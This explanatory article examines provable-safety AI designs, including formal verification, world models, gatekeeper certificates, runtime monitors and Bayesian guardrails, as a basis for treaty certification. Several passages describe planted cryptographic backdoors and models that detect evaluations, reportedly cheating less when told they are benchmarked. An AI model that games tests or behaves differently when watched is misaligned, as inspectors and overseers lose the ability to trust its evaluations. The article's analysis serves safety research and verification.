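# Provable-safety AI designs as a basis for international certification

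## What would it mean to certify an AI system by proof instead of by testing?

Provable-safety designs are proposals to build AI systems whose safety is established by a mathematical certificate. The certificate is a proof, or a proven upper limit on the probability of some harm, showing that the system meets a written safety standard, given an explicit mathematical description of its environment. Researchers call these designs guaranteed safe AI. Some proponents argue that such certificates could be useful between states that distrust one another, since a government could check a rival's certificate without relying on the developers' claims about the system.

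Regulators certify aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices before anyone may use them, and a national regulator can demand a manufacturer's records or shut down its factory. Under a treaty, the state where a developer operates would have to show the other parties that an AI system meets a standard they have all agreed on before the developer could build or deploy it. The other parties have no police powers in that state, and they have reason to suspect that its government would gain from passing off a dangerous system as safe. The evidence therefore has to hold up even if the party supplying it is dishonest.

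### What behavioural tests can establish

Developers mostly judge a new model by giving it tasks and watching what it does, and specialists called red-teamers try to provoke it into harmful behaviour. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which introduced the term in its title, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) accept that such tests find real faults, which a developer can then fix. But they argue that the tests don't guarantee safety, because red-teamers may miss a serious fault. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

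Test results are a reliable guide to how a system will behave later only if later conditions resemble those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. One may conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles if driving conditions stay the same. But if human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, that figure may no longer hold. The inference is fairly weak even if conditions don't change, because a car that fails on average once in a million miles still has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

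Between rivals, the larger worry is a deliberately planted fault. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering its input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-back data, and the model will pass. But such checks miss odd behaviour on rare inputs, and the firm may have trained the model so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, secures approval every time. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant such a backdoor in any model so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the tampered and clean models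 differ. For certain simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can inspect all the weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's behaviour.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who manipulates only the labels on training examples cannot achieve the secrecy of a cryptographic backdoor. A defender who holds the weights, and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, can reconstruct the rule that sets the backdoor off. This should reassure a company worried about contaminated data. It should reassure a treaty partner much less, because a state that trains its own model also controls the weights and the randomness of training, and the known cryptographic backdoors are inserted through those.

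A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable real work. One test measured whether a model respects warnings it encounters during a task. The models stated in their reasoning that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They often misjudged the test's purpose, succeeding in 22.8% of attempts when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions and in 61.3% when they identified it correctly.

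An inspector would fear the opposite gap, in which a model behaves better when it is being tested. There is some early evidence of this too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task built to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. peralice calls the work, which took only a couple of days, very tentative. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change when they only told a model that it was being evaluated, so the effect seems to vary with the model and the wording. For a treaty, the direction of the effect matters less than the risk that a test score may describe little beyond the test conditions. A government that wanted to deceive inspectors could also train a model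 to tell their tests from ordinary use.

### Formal verification

Other branches of engineering have moved beyond trial and error by developing theory. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The counterpart in computing is formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as it should. Tegmark and Omohundro write in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that by 2000 engineers already routinely used automated provers to check chip designs and critical software.

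For example, the part of a cash machine's software that handles a withdrawal receives two whole numbers, the customer's balance and the amount requested. If the amount is no larger than the balance, the program subtracts it. Otherwise it leaves the balance unchanged. The bank wants to be sure that an account that starts at zero or above never ends below zero. That requirement, written in a formal language, is the *specification*.

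Testing every case is impractical. If the machine stores each number in 32 bits, there are 2⁶³ combinations of a non-negative balance and an amount, and a computer testing a billion per second would need nearly 300 years. The proof needs only two cases. If the amount is no larger than the balance, the new balance is the old balance minus the amount, which is at least zero. If the amount is larger, the balance doesn't change, so it is still at least zero. Every input falls under one of these cases, so the proof covers them all, including those nobody would have thought to test.

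Suppose a dishonest programmer adds a line that skips the check and subtracts anyway if the amount is exactly 1,618,033. A million random tests would have roughly one chance in 4,300 of including that amount. The proof would fail, because it must also cover this new case, where nothing keeps the balance from falling below zero.

The same program also shows how a proof can be correct and still not prevent a bad outcome. If a customer asks to withdraw minus 100, the request passes the check because minus 100 is smaller than the balance, and subtracting it adds 100 to the account. The bank loses money even though the program meets its specification, because nobody specified that a withdrawal must not increase the customer's balance.

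A second trap concerns the *model*, the mathematical description of the system and its surroundings on which the proof depends. (In machine learning, the word also means the trained AI system itself.) The proof above treats whole numbers as having no upper limit, but the usual kind of 32-bit number stops at 2,147,483,647. If a customer with a balance of 2 billion withdraws minus 2 billion, the new balance should be 4 billion, but on many computers it wraps round to about minus 295 million. The account is then overdrawn, even though the proof is still valid for numbers with no upper limit.

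A formal *proof* is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A *proof checker* is a small program that checks every step. The checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of something that does not follow from the axioms. Dalrymple and colleagues also apply the word to probabilities: a bound on the chance of failure is sound if the true chance never exceeds it. The *trusted base* is everything that has to be right for the guarantee to hold in practice, which includes the checker, the axioms, the specification, the model and the hardware. Hardware is included because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips they run on.

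Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. With 20 options per line, there are about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences of 50 lines, nearly all of them useless, and each extra line multiplies that number by 20. A checker only has to go through the 50 lines it is given. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of Metamath, a system for writing mathematics in full formal detail. Its proof checker is only 300 lines of Python code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Yet it can check any proof in the standard axioms of set theory, which are enough to express all of mainstream mathematics.

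The source of a proof does not matter, because the checker gives the same result whether the proof came from a mathematician or from an AI system that nobody trusts. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI systems write both programs and proofs, but never the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people would not need to understand the system or its proof, as long as they understood the checker's few hundred lines of code.

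### Where the idea comes from

Tegmark and Omohundro credit the computer scientist George Necula with *proof-carrying code*, which he proposed in his 1998 thesis. The supplier of a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys certain rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The technique was originally used to prove modest properties such as type safety, which means that a program never treats one kind of data as if it were another.

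Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trace their joint approach to Omohundro's 2013 paper *Autonomous Technology and the greater human good* and a lecture Tegmark gave in 2018. In their 2023 paper, they extended proof-carrying code to the most powerful AI systems, reasoning that even a machine far more intelligent than people cannot prove a false theorem. The paper also included a certification scheme. Just as a drug company in the United States must satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new medicine, the developer of a potentially harmful AI system would have to prove that the system meets agreed safety standards before deploying it. Sufficiently powerful chips would enforce this by refusing to run any program without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro saw this as the only path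 to guaranteed control over such systems, but conceded that some of the components did not yet exist.

A larger group took up the idea in May 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper has seventeen authors, including Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and both Tegmark and Omohundro. The lead authors were David Dalrymple, of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse of Oxford University. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple had been working on separate research plans. They say the AI summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 made clear to them how similar those plans were, and that this was a key cause of the paper.

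In one family of designs, a verifier derives a quantitative guarantee from a safety specification and a model of the world. The specification sets the level of risk that society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. Because it is an explicit document, regulators and other outsiders can read it and challenge the assumptions behind it.

The paper's fifth section extends this point to parties that have little trust in one another. It argues that a proof certificate can verify, with minimal trust among the parties, that a system conforms to a specification they can all audit. The paper considers such verification critical to coordination between many parties. It cites nuclear arms control as a precedent, arguing that several international nuclear treaties were ratified in significant part because each party could verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for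 military purposes.

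## How does a guaranteed-safe design produce its guarantee?

A guaranteed-safe design adds three components to an AI system: a *safety specification*, a model of the system's surroundings (the *world model*), and a *verifier*. The first two appeared in the cash-machine example. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Suppose that an AI system controls an electricity grid and decides each hour which power stations run. The grid needs some generating capacity in reserve, because homes lose power if demand exceeds supply. The specification might therefore require that the chance of the reserve ever running out be at most one in 100,000. Nobody can tell from the controller's code alone whether it meets that limit, because shutting down a gas plant may be harmless on a mild evening but cause a blackout in a cold spell. As Dalrymple and colleagues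 point out, a verifier without a world model can check only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, for example that the controller never orders a station to exceed its rated power. The verifier needs a world model, in this case a description of the grid, to prove anything about blackouts.

The world model is separate from any picture of the world the AI system may have learned in training. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, stresses this in *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The AI system itself can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues think an understandable world model may be easier to produce than an understandable AI system. They give the example of chess, whose rules are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

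### Definition 3.1

The paper's Definition 3.1 sets three conditions for calling a system guaranteed safe. The specification must express how much risk society accepts. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof certificate, a bound on a probability, or an asymptotic guarantee (one that becomes exact only as computing time grows without limit). The world model must cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen, as a precaution. If the specification concerned blackouts of any cause, a grid model that left out cyberattacks would fail this last condition.

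An appendix restates the definition in symbols. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing the next action, given everything the system has observed and done so far. The world model *m* takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of policy and world model, such as the probability that the reserve never runs out. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), sometimes as a range. The system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted set, which for the grid would be all values of 0.99999 or higher.

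The world model may return several probability distributions because some uncertainties have no known odds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since an accurate and readable model of it may be impossible. The model lists a range of possible actions, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for all of them. For example, a model of an electricity grid could allow demand at half-time in a football match to surge by any amount up to a stated maximum, without predicting how many viewers will boil a kettle.

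### How strong each component has to be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked, without considering how hard it would be to achieve.

World models range from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no explicit world model, and the assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data, where a verifier cannot use them. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. A verifier could calculate with it, but an auditor would have little basis for believing the results. At level 2, machine learning produces a range of possible causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. At level 3, experts in the field audit the causal models in full. This is the lowest level at which a treaty partner's own specialists could review every assumption behind the guarantee.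 *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original thesis of a research programme at the British agency ARIA, aimed for levels 2 to 4.

Level 4 requires a proof that the world model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning that the model, though simplified, covers everything physics allows. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories, though unfinished, are completely accurate in certain domains, and that gaps such as quantum gravity are irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would also have to keep the system within those domains. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the computation would be immense.

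Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Proofs about ordinary software come close to Level 5. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, describes verified software as a simpler case in which the world model is implicit in the logic of the specification. The cash-machine proof in the previous section required no assumptions about customers, but it did require that numbers have no upper limit. One system can also mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

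Specifications range from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, a complete statement of everything people might want in every context. At level 1, a pool of human judges assesses the system, so the verifier has no formal statement to prove. Level 2 uses a specification in ordinary language, so its meaning depends on how a black-box AI system interprets it. Control engineers routinely work at level 3, writing formal specifications by hand for limited properties, such as a drone staying within a safe region. The grid's reserve requirement is also at level 3. Level 4 puts a logical formula at the top but uses neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define. At level 5, AI systems write the specification and people audit every part of it.

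A specification can do more than list forbidden states. Dalrymple's example is an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The framework excludes goals without an upper limit, such as making as much money as possible. Dalrymple and colleagues want a system to be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no pressure to keep optimising. For example, a controller that has to keep the risk of a blackout below one in 100,000 can stop optimising once it meets that requirement.

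The verifier's scale matters most for certification. It runs from 0 to 10, and levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough forms of testing. At level 6, the verifier would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever. A program that tried random withdrawals on the cash machine would eventually try 1,618,033, the amount that triggered the planted fault. But a clean result after a million attempts would mean little, and level 6 gives no way to calculate how much remains unchecked. Level 8 adds a formula for this, so an inspector would know that a million tests cover only about one in nine trillion of the possible combinations of balance and amount. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model, and includes proofs that the probability is zero. Level 10 adds that people can read and check the proof themselves, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider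 level 9 sufficient for formal proofs.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" concludes that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. For the ARIA programme, Dalrymple also accepted level 7, which combines eventual coverage with a deliberate search for the worst cases. Definition 3.1 permits this because it allows asymptotic guarantees. A government assessing a rival's system would have good reason to insist on at least level 8, because a level 7 verifier has to stop at some point and then gives no figure for the remaining risk.

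### The gatekeeper workflow

ARIA's programme proposed combining the components in what Dalrymple calls a *gatekeeper*. One target use was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid, a task that cost the UK £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). ARIA has since cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand, but the original workflow is still the most detailed account of how a guaranteed-safe system would operate.

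The first step is to write the world model and the specification. Grid engineers would work with AI assistants that extract data from spreadsheets, technical drawings and scientific papers, and turn plain-language descriptions into mathematics. The engineers would then audit the result. Dalrymple insists on this human check because the certificate relies on the model to define what can happen, so an error in the model would undermine everything that follows.

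Next, a training process turns a powerful AI model into a controller for the grid. The goal is a neural network that performs well and is easy to verify. A separate AI system searches for a certificate showing that this controller meets the specification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) defines a certificate as an efficiently checkable argument about the controller composed with the world model. The certificate therefore applies to the two together and must be checked again if either changes.

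A formally verified proof checker then checks the certificate. If the certificate is valid, the controller may go into service. If not, the software returns an error message or a counterexample, a specific situation in which the proof fails. The training process can add the counterexample to its data and try again. As in proof-carrying code, nobody has to trust the AI systems that propose the controller and search for the proof.

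ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), another call for proposals, describes a secure facility in which frontier AI stays contained while it produces narrower applications, each with a guarantee for its own context of use. The frontier models themselves never operate the grid. A guaranteed-safe design contains them by verifying their outputs, whereas earlier containment proposals, known as boxing, mostly restricted the kinds of channel through which a system could affect the outside world.

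Checking a controller in advance means covering every situation it might meet, and the number of situations can grow exponentially. Dalrymple therefore also considers a verifier fast enough to check each decision while the system is running. This may be much easier to compute, but it would be less convenient under a treaty. A foreign inspector can examine an advance certificate before deployment, whereas real-time checks protect people only while the operator keeps them on.

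### A certificate for the grid

A certificate can be a function rather than a long chain of logical steps. Dalrymple's list of useful kinds includes *barrier certificates* and *reach-avoid supermartingales*, both of which assign a number to every state of the system. In its simplest form, a barrier certificate has a low value wherever the system may start and a high value wherever harm occurs. If the value can never rise as the system runs, the system can never reach a harmful state. When chance is involved, it may be impossible to rule out every rise. A *supermartingale* is a quantity that may go up or down but never rises on average, like a gambler's winnings at a casino where no game favours the player. A reach-avoid supermartingale is used to bound the probability that a system reaches its goal while avoiding harm.

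The grid example needs only the part about avoiding harm. Let *k* be the number of blocks of spare generating capacity. It starts at 6, and harm occurs if it reaches 0. According to the world model, under the proposed controller, *k* rises by 1 each hour with probability 0.9 and falls by 1 with probability 0.1.

The certificate is the function V(*k*) = (1/9)ᵏ. It equals 1 when the reserve is gone, and each extra block makes it nine times smaller. To check it, one computes the expected value of V an hour from now:

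0.9 × (1/9)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1/9)ᵏ × (0.1 + 0.9) = (1/9)ᵏ

The result is the present value of V, so V never rises on average. V stays at 1 in any future where the reserve has run out. The average of V over all possible futures of the grid up to some later hour, weighted by their probabilities, is therefore no higher than its starting value. V is 1 in every future with a blackout and never below zero in the others, so the probability of a blackout by that hour cannot exceed the starting value of V. This holds for any later hour, so the chance of ever running out is at most (1/9)⁶, or about 1.9 in a million, which is well within the specification's limit of one in 100,000.

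Simulation would have been a poor substitute for the proof. If the risk of a blackout were 1.9 in a million per run, a batch of 100,000 simulated runs would contain no blackout about 83% of the time. A simulation also covers only a finite period, whereas the proof covers unlimited time.

The certificate also applies beyond the model used to derive it. If the chance of a fall is *p*, the same calculation multiplies V by (1 − *p*)/9 + 9*p*, which is at most 1 whenever *p* is 0.1 or less. The guarantee therefore holds even if *p* varies unpredictably from hour to hour, as long as it never exceeds 0.1. Engineers can meet Definition 3.1's requirement for caution by setting a limit that the true odds will not exceed, without knowing those odds exactly.

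A real grid has thousands of interacting variables, so nobody could write down a suitable V by hand. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026 for the ARIA programme she now directs, proposes training neural networks to serve as the function. The training can be as long and opaque as necessary, because checking that the finished function has the right properties takes far less work than finding it. The check would still take much more work than one line of algebra, because it has to cover every state of the grid.

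Dalrymple also considers a weaker kind of certificate for problems where a proof isn't feasible. The verifier estimates the risk by random sampling and publishes a complete record of its calculation. The checker confirms that the record is valid and that the random numbers match a public source. Without the public source, a dishonest developer could keep drawing numbers until the estimate looked good.

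### When the world model is wrong

Suppose the engineers misjudged the grid, and the true chance of a fall in any hour is 0.3. The probability of ever running out from six blocks is then (3/7)⁶, or about 0.6%, which is some 3,300 times the certified figure and far above the limit in the specification. The proof still contains no error, and a checker would still accept it, because the proof only establishes what follows if the chance of a fall is at most 0.1.

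The engineers could protect themselves by assuming from the start that the chance of a fall could be anything up to 0.3. The function (3/7)ᵏ is then a valid certificate. But the grid would have to start with 16 blocks in reserve instead of 6 to bring the certified risk back down to 1.9 in a million or less. The operator would pay for ten extra blocks of capacity that may never be needed, which gives a developer a reason to argue for a more optimistic model.

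Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple rule for accounting for uncertainty about the world model. If a proof covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, one should believe that the system will meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a second completes a million steps in less than 12 days. Over that period, the lower bound is only about 0.37 if ε is one in a million, but about 0.999 if ε is one in a billion.

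Even then, the remaining 0.001 probability that the model is wrong is more than 500 times the risk of 1.9 in a million that the grid certificate allows. For the two to be about equal over a million steps, the model's chance of error would have to be roughly two in a trillion per step.

The rule is deliberately pessimistic because it counts every error in the model as a violation of the specification. If the model uses 0.1 for the chance of a fall and the true chance is 0.3, the error is 0.2 per step. After 20 steps, the rule would guarantee only a 1% chance that the grid still had power, although the true chance is above 99%.

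A more serious limitation is that no proof can supply ε, which has to come from evidence about the world. If engineers compare the model with reality at *N* independent steps and find no error, they can say with 95% confidence that ε is below about 3/*N*. To support a figure of one in a billion, they would need three billion steps without an error, which would take about 95 years at one step a second, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout. Understanding the physical mechanism well can justify more confidence than raw observation, which is one reason to prefer models that experts can audit. Still, much of the uncertainty that makes behavioural tests unreliable remains as uncertainty about the world model.

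Making the model explicit nevertheless helps an outside inspector, who can find the figure of 0.1 in the grid model, ask where it came from and compare it with the grid's records. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specification and the surrounding assumptions, so people should concentrate their audits there. Whether anyone can write an adequate model for systems less confined than a power grid is much disputed.

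### Monitors, backups and expiry dates

The guarantee can fail after deployment if the world model is wrong or goes out of date. Dalrymple's workflow therefore includes a *runtime monitor*, which compares incoming data with the model, especially with the assumptions the proof depends on. If they diverge, a backup controller takes over. The backup is essential for systems like a live grid or a moving car, because an operator cannot simply switch off the controller.

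The backup gives up some performance for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues envisage a main system that follows a full set of driving rules in the conditions engineers designed it for, and a backup that satisfies a smaller core of safety rules but assumes less about the surroundings. On the grid, the backup might run expensive gas plants around the clock. Ammann would certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup as a single system. This makes sense because a reliable backup is of little use if the monitor activates it too late.

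The grid shows how that could happen. Suppose the monitor raises the alarm if the reserve fell in 11 or more of the last 50 hours. If the model is right, about 1% of 50-hour periods trigger a false alarm, which amounts to one or two a year. If the true chance of a fall is 0.3, the monitor detects the problem within 50 hours about 92% of the time. However, in the unlucky cases where a grid with these odds and six blocks of reserve runs out of power, it does so after 15 hours on average. The monitor would be useful against a gradual change in a grid that had already built up a large reserve, but its alarm would usually come too late if the model was wrong from the first day. Handing over to the backup whenever the reserve falls to, say, three blocks would cover more of those early cases.

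Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest limiting how long a certificate lasts. The system runs for a fixed period, then shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. A shorter period leaves the verifier less to prove, so a controller may get a guarantee for that period even if it could never get one for unlimited time.

For example, an AI system might propose a cheaper controller for the grid that behaves as before up to ten blocks of reserve, but makes a rise and a fall equally likely above that. The original certificate fails at 11 blocks, where the expected value of V an hour later is about 4.6 times its present value, so the checker rejects the proof and returns *k* = 11 as a counterexample. No other certificate could prove the unlimited guarantee, because a blackout is certain given unlimited time. Above ten blocks, a reserve that is equally likely to rise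 or fall always returns to ten eventually, and each return brings another small chance of running all the way down.

Over a single year, the same controller again satisfies a limit of one in 100,000. V is already tiny at 11 blocks, so even when it rises there, it gains on average no more than about 1.1 in ten billion per hour, which adds up to at most one in a million over the 8,760 hours in a year. Adding the starting value of 1.9 in a million puts the risk of a blackout during the year at no more than about 2.9 in a million.

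A one-year certificate also reduces the effect of errors in the model. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each hourly step, the rule for *n* steps gives a probability of about 0.991 that it makes no errors in a year, compared with 0.37 over a million steps. At the end of the year, the operator would have to apply for a new certificate based on the grid's reserve at that time, and inspectors could require a world model that accounted for the year's data.

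## Which other designs promise provable safety, and what does each one prove?

ARIA's gatekeeper would let a neural network run the grid if a certificate covered the network and a model of the grid together. Tegmark and Omohundro would instead replace the network with ordinary software and verify that software. Yoshua Bengio wants a separate AI system to estimate the risk of each action before it is taken, and he has helped prove conditions under which the estimate is unlikely to be too low. It may also be possible to prove facts about a trained network directly. Each design would give a treaty inspector a different kind of evidence, which the inspector could not always check.

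### Proof-carrying systems

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs in their proof-carrying scheme will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. They think the inner workings of language models are far too messy for easy formal verification.

They also argue that a neural network's real advantage is in learning. Its output changes smoothly as its weights change, so each step of training can use calculus to find small adjustments that would reduce the errors. Nothing similar guides a search through all possible Python programs, whose number grows exponentially with their length. But once training has found a good method, the smoothness is no longer needed, and conventional software could carry out the same method on the same chips.

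In one of their proposed research problems, for example, a developer trains a network to sort lists. An AI tool then examines the weights and recovers the algorithm the network has learned, which might be Quicksort, a standard method that takes only a few lines of code. A prover could then show that this code always returns the original items in the right order. Nobody has to show that the code matches the network. If the tool misreads the weights, either the proof fails or the developer gets a correct sorting program that works differently from the network.

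Mechanistic interpretability means working out how a network computes its results. A language model could also write the code itself, but Tegmark and Omohundro suspect that turning all of one's own knowledge into code takes at least human-level intelligence. The method would then become available only after the AI systems it was supposed to make safe, so they also propose having a second AI system, with full access to the first one's weights, write the code.

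They expect the verified software to perform as well as the network it replaces. Their evidence is that older methods beat neural networks at some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known data points when there are only a few variables. These tasks are much simpler than translation or conversation, where they acknowledge that machine learning outperforms anything people know how to code. A language model's skill may consist largely of billions of small associations, with no short algorithm like Quicksort to extract. If so, the extracted program could be as hard to verify as the network.

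Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to guaranteed control, partly because of Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees a proof for any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful adversary may find. That is correct within a formal model. But a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find, so a treaty that required a proof would also keep some safe systems out of use.

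The scheme extends to physical machines through *provable contracts*, secure hardware that checks an action against a formal rule before allowing it. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that designs a virus with AI, pays a laboratory to make the DNA and releases the virus from drones. Under their scheme, the design software would produce only designs with a proof of safety, the DNA synthesiser would not run without one, and the drones would not take off. A *meta-contract* sets the rules for creating or changing other contracts, for example by defining a voting procedure. Under a treaty, it might require every party's signature before anyone could relax a limit. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

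An inspector would receive the program, its specification and the proof, and could run a proof checker from a source they choose. The result would be as trustworthy and as narrow as the cash-machine proof. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would still need a world model of human biology. The contracts also depend on hardware that attackers cannot tamper with.

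### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a *Scientist AI* that would explain the world without acting in it. Its world model would generate theories about cause and effect, and its inference machine would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. In ARIA's workflow, people audit a world model before the verifier uses it, whereas a Scientist AI would learn many competing theories from data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well.

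Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system risks escaping human control only if it combines intelligence, goals and the means to affect its surroundings. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only compute probabilities. It could therefore serve as a *guardrail* for other AI systems. If it estimated that a proposed action was too likely to cause harm, the action would not go ahead. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it checked, since otherwise that system might find a way around it, so a guardrail for frontier AI would have to be a frontier system itself.

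A user could also turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal and having other software carry out the answers, so certifying the model alone would not be enough. *AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls across the whole system.

### The Bayesian harm bound

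*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) examines whether a guardrail's risk estimate can come with a guarantee. It considers a set of theories about the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the guardrail follows the majority of theories on whether an action is dangerous, it may overrule the right one. If it always adopts the most pessimistic forecast, the true risk cannot be higher, but a single implausible theory could then block every action. The guardrail therefore needs to take account of how plausible each theory is.

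Each theory starts with a *prior* weight, and the weights add up to 1. As data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory assigned to those data, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. The results are the *posterior* weights.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then reports the highest probability of harm under any theory it kept. Let P be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the acceptable chance of failure. Bengio and colleagues proved that if α is less than δ × P, then with probability at least 1 − δ the reported figure is at least the true probability of harm at every step and for every action.

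Like the grid certificate, the proof uses a supermartingale. If the true theory generates the data, 1 divided by its current weight never rises on average. This quantity starts at 1/P and is never negative, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight stays above δ × P, and therefore above α. As long as it does, the guardrail keeps the true theory, because no combined weight can exceed 1, and the highest figure among the theories it keeps cannot be lower than the true figure.

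Suppose two theories of the power grid start with equal weight. One puts the chance that the reserve falls in any given hour at 0.1, and the other puts it at 0.3. With six blocks in reserve, they imply a blackout risk of 1.9 in a million and 0.6% respectively. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.025. The guardrail initially keeps both theories, reports a risk of 0.6% and rejects the controller. The engineers then test the controller with a much larger reserve. If the true chance is 0.1, the pessimistic theory's weight takes about 32 hours on average to drop below 0.025, and the reported risk for six blocks then falls to 1.9 in a million. If the true chance is 0.3, the guardrail has at most a 5% chance of ever discarding the right theory.

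If the true chance is 0.5, however, the theorem offers no protection, because neither theory is true. The guarantee requires the true theory to be on the list from the start. This assumes less than requiring a single correct world model, since the list can be infinite, but it is still a very strong assumption for the open world.

Choosing α is also difficult, because it depends on the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody can identify. In the Scientist AI design, a theory's prior weight falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. A theory of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, would start with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. The guardrail would then keep theories with almost no plausibility, and some of them would probably predict harm from nearly any action. The true theory's weight will normally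 rise far above where it started as data accumulate, but a guarantee that covers every step has to allow for the worst case.

Bengio and colleagues also proved a result for data drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. In this case, the guardrail needs only the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. After enough data, the probability of harm under this theory is at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. Bengio and colleagues also consider the assumption of independent data unrealistic.

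They tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The machine exploded if a payout exceeded a threshold, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 turns for each guardrail. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' forecasts, which has no guarantee. There were 1,024 theories with equal prior weights, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 1 in 20,000, and the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds 1 in 1,024.

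Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. In the experiment, a guardrail that allows any action with up to a 10% chance of an explosion could permit a 93% chance of one over 25 turns. The theorem limits the risk of each decision, whereas the grid certificate limited the risk over the system's whole lifetime. A treaty would need a lifetime limit, or a cap on the number of decisions.

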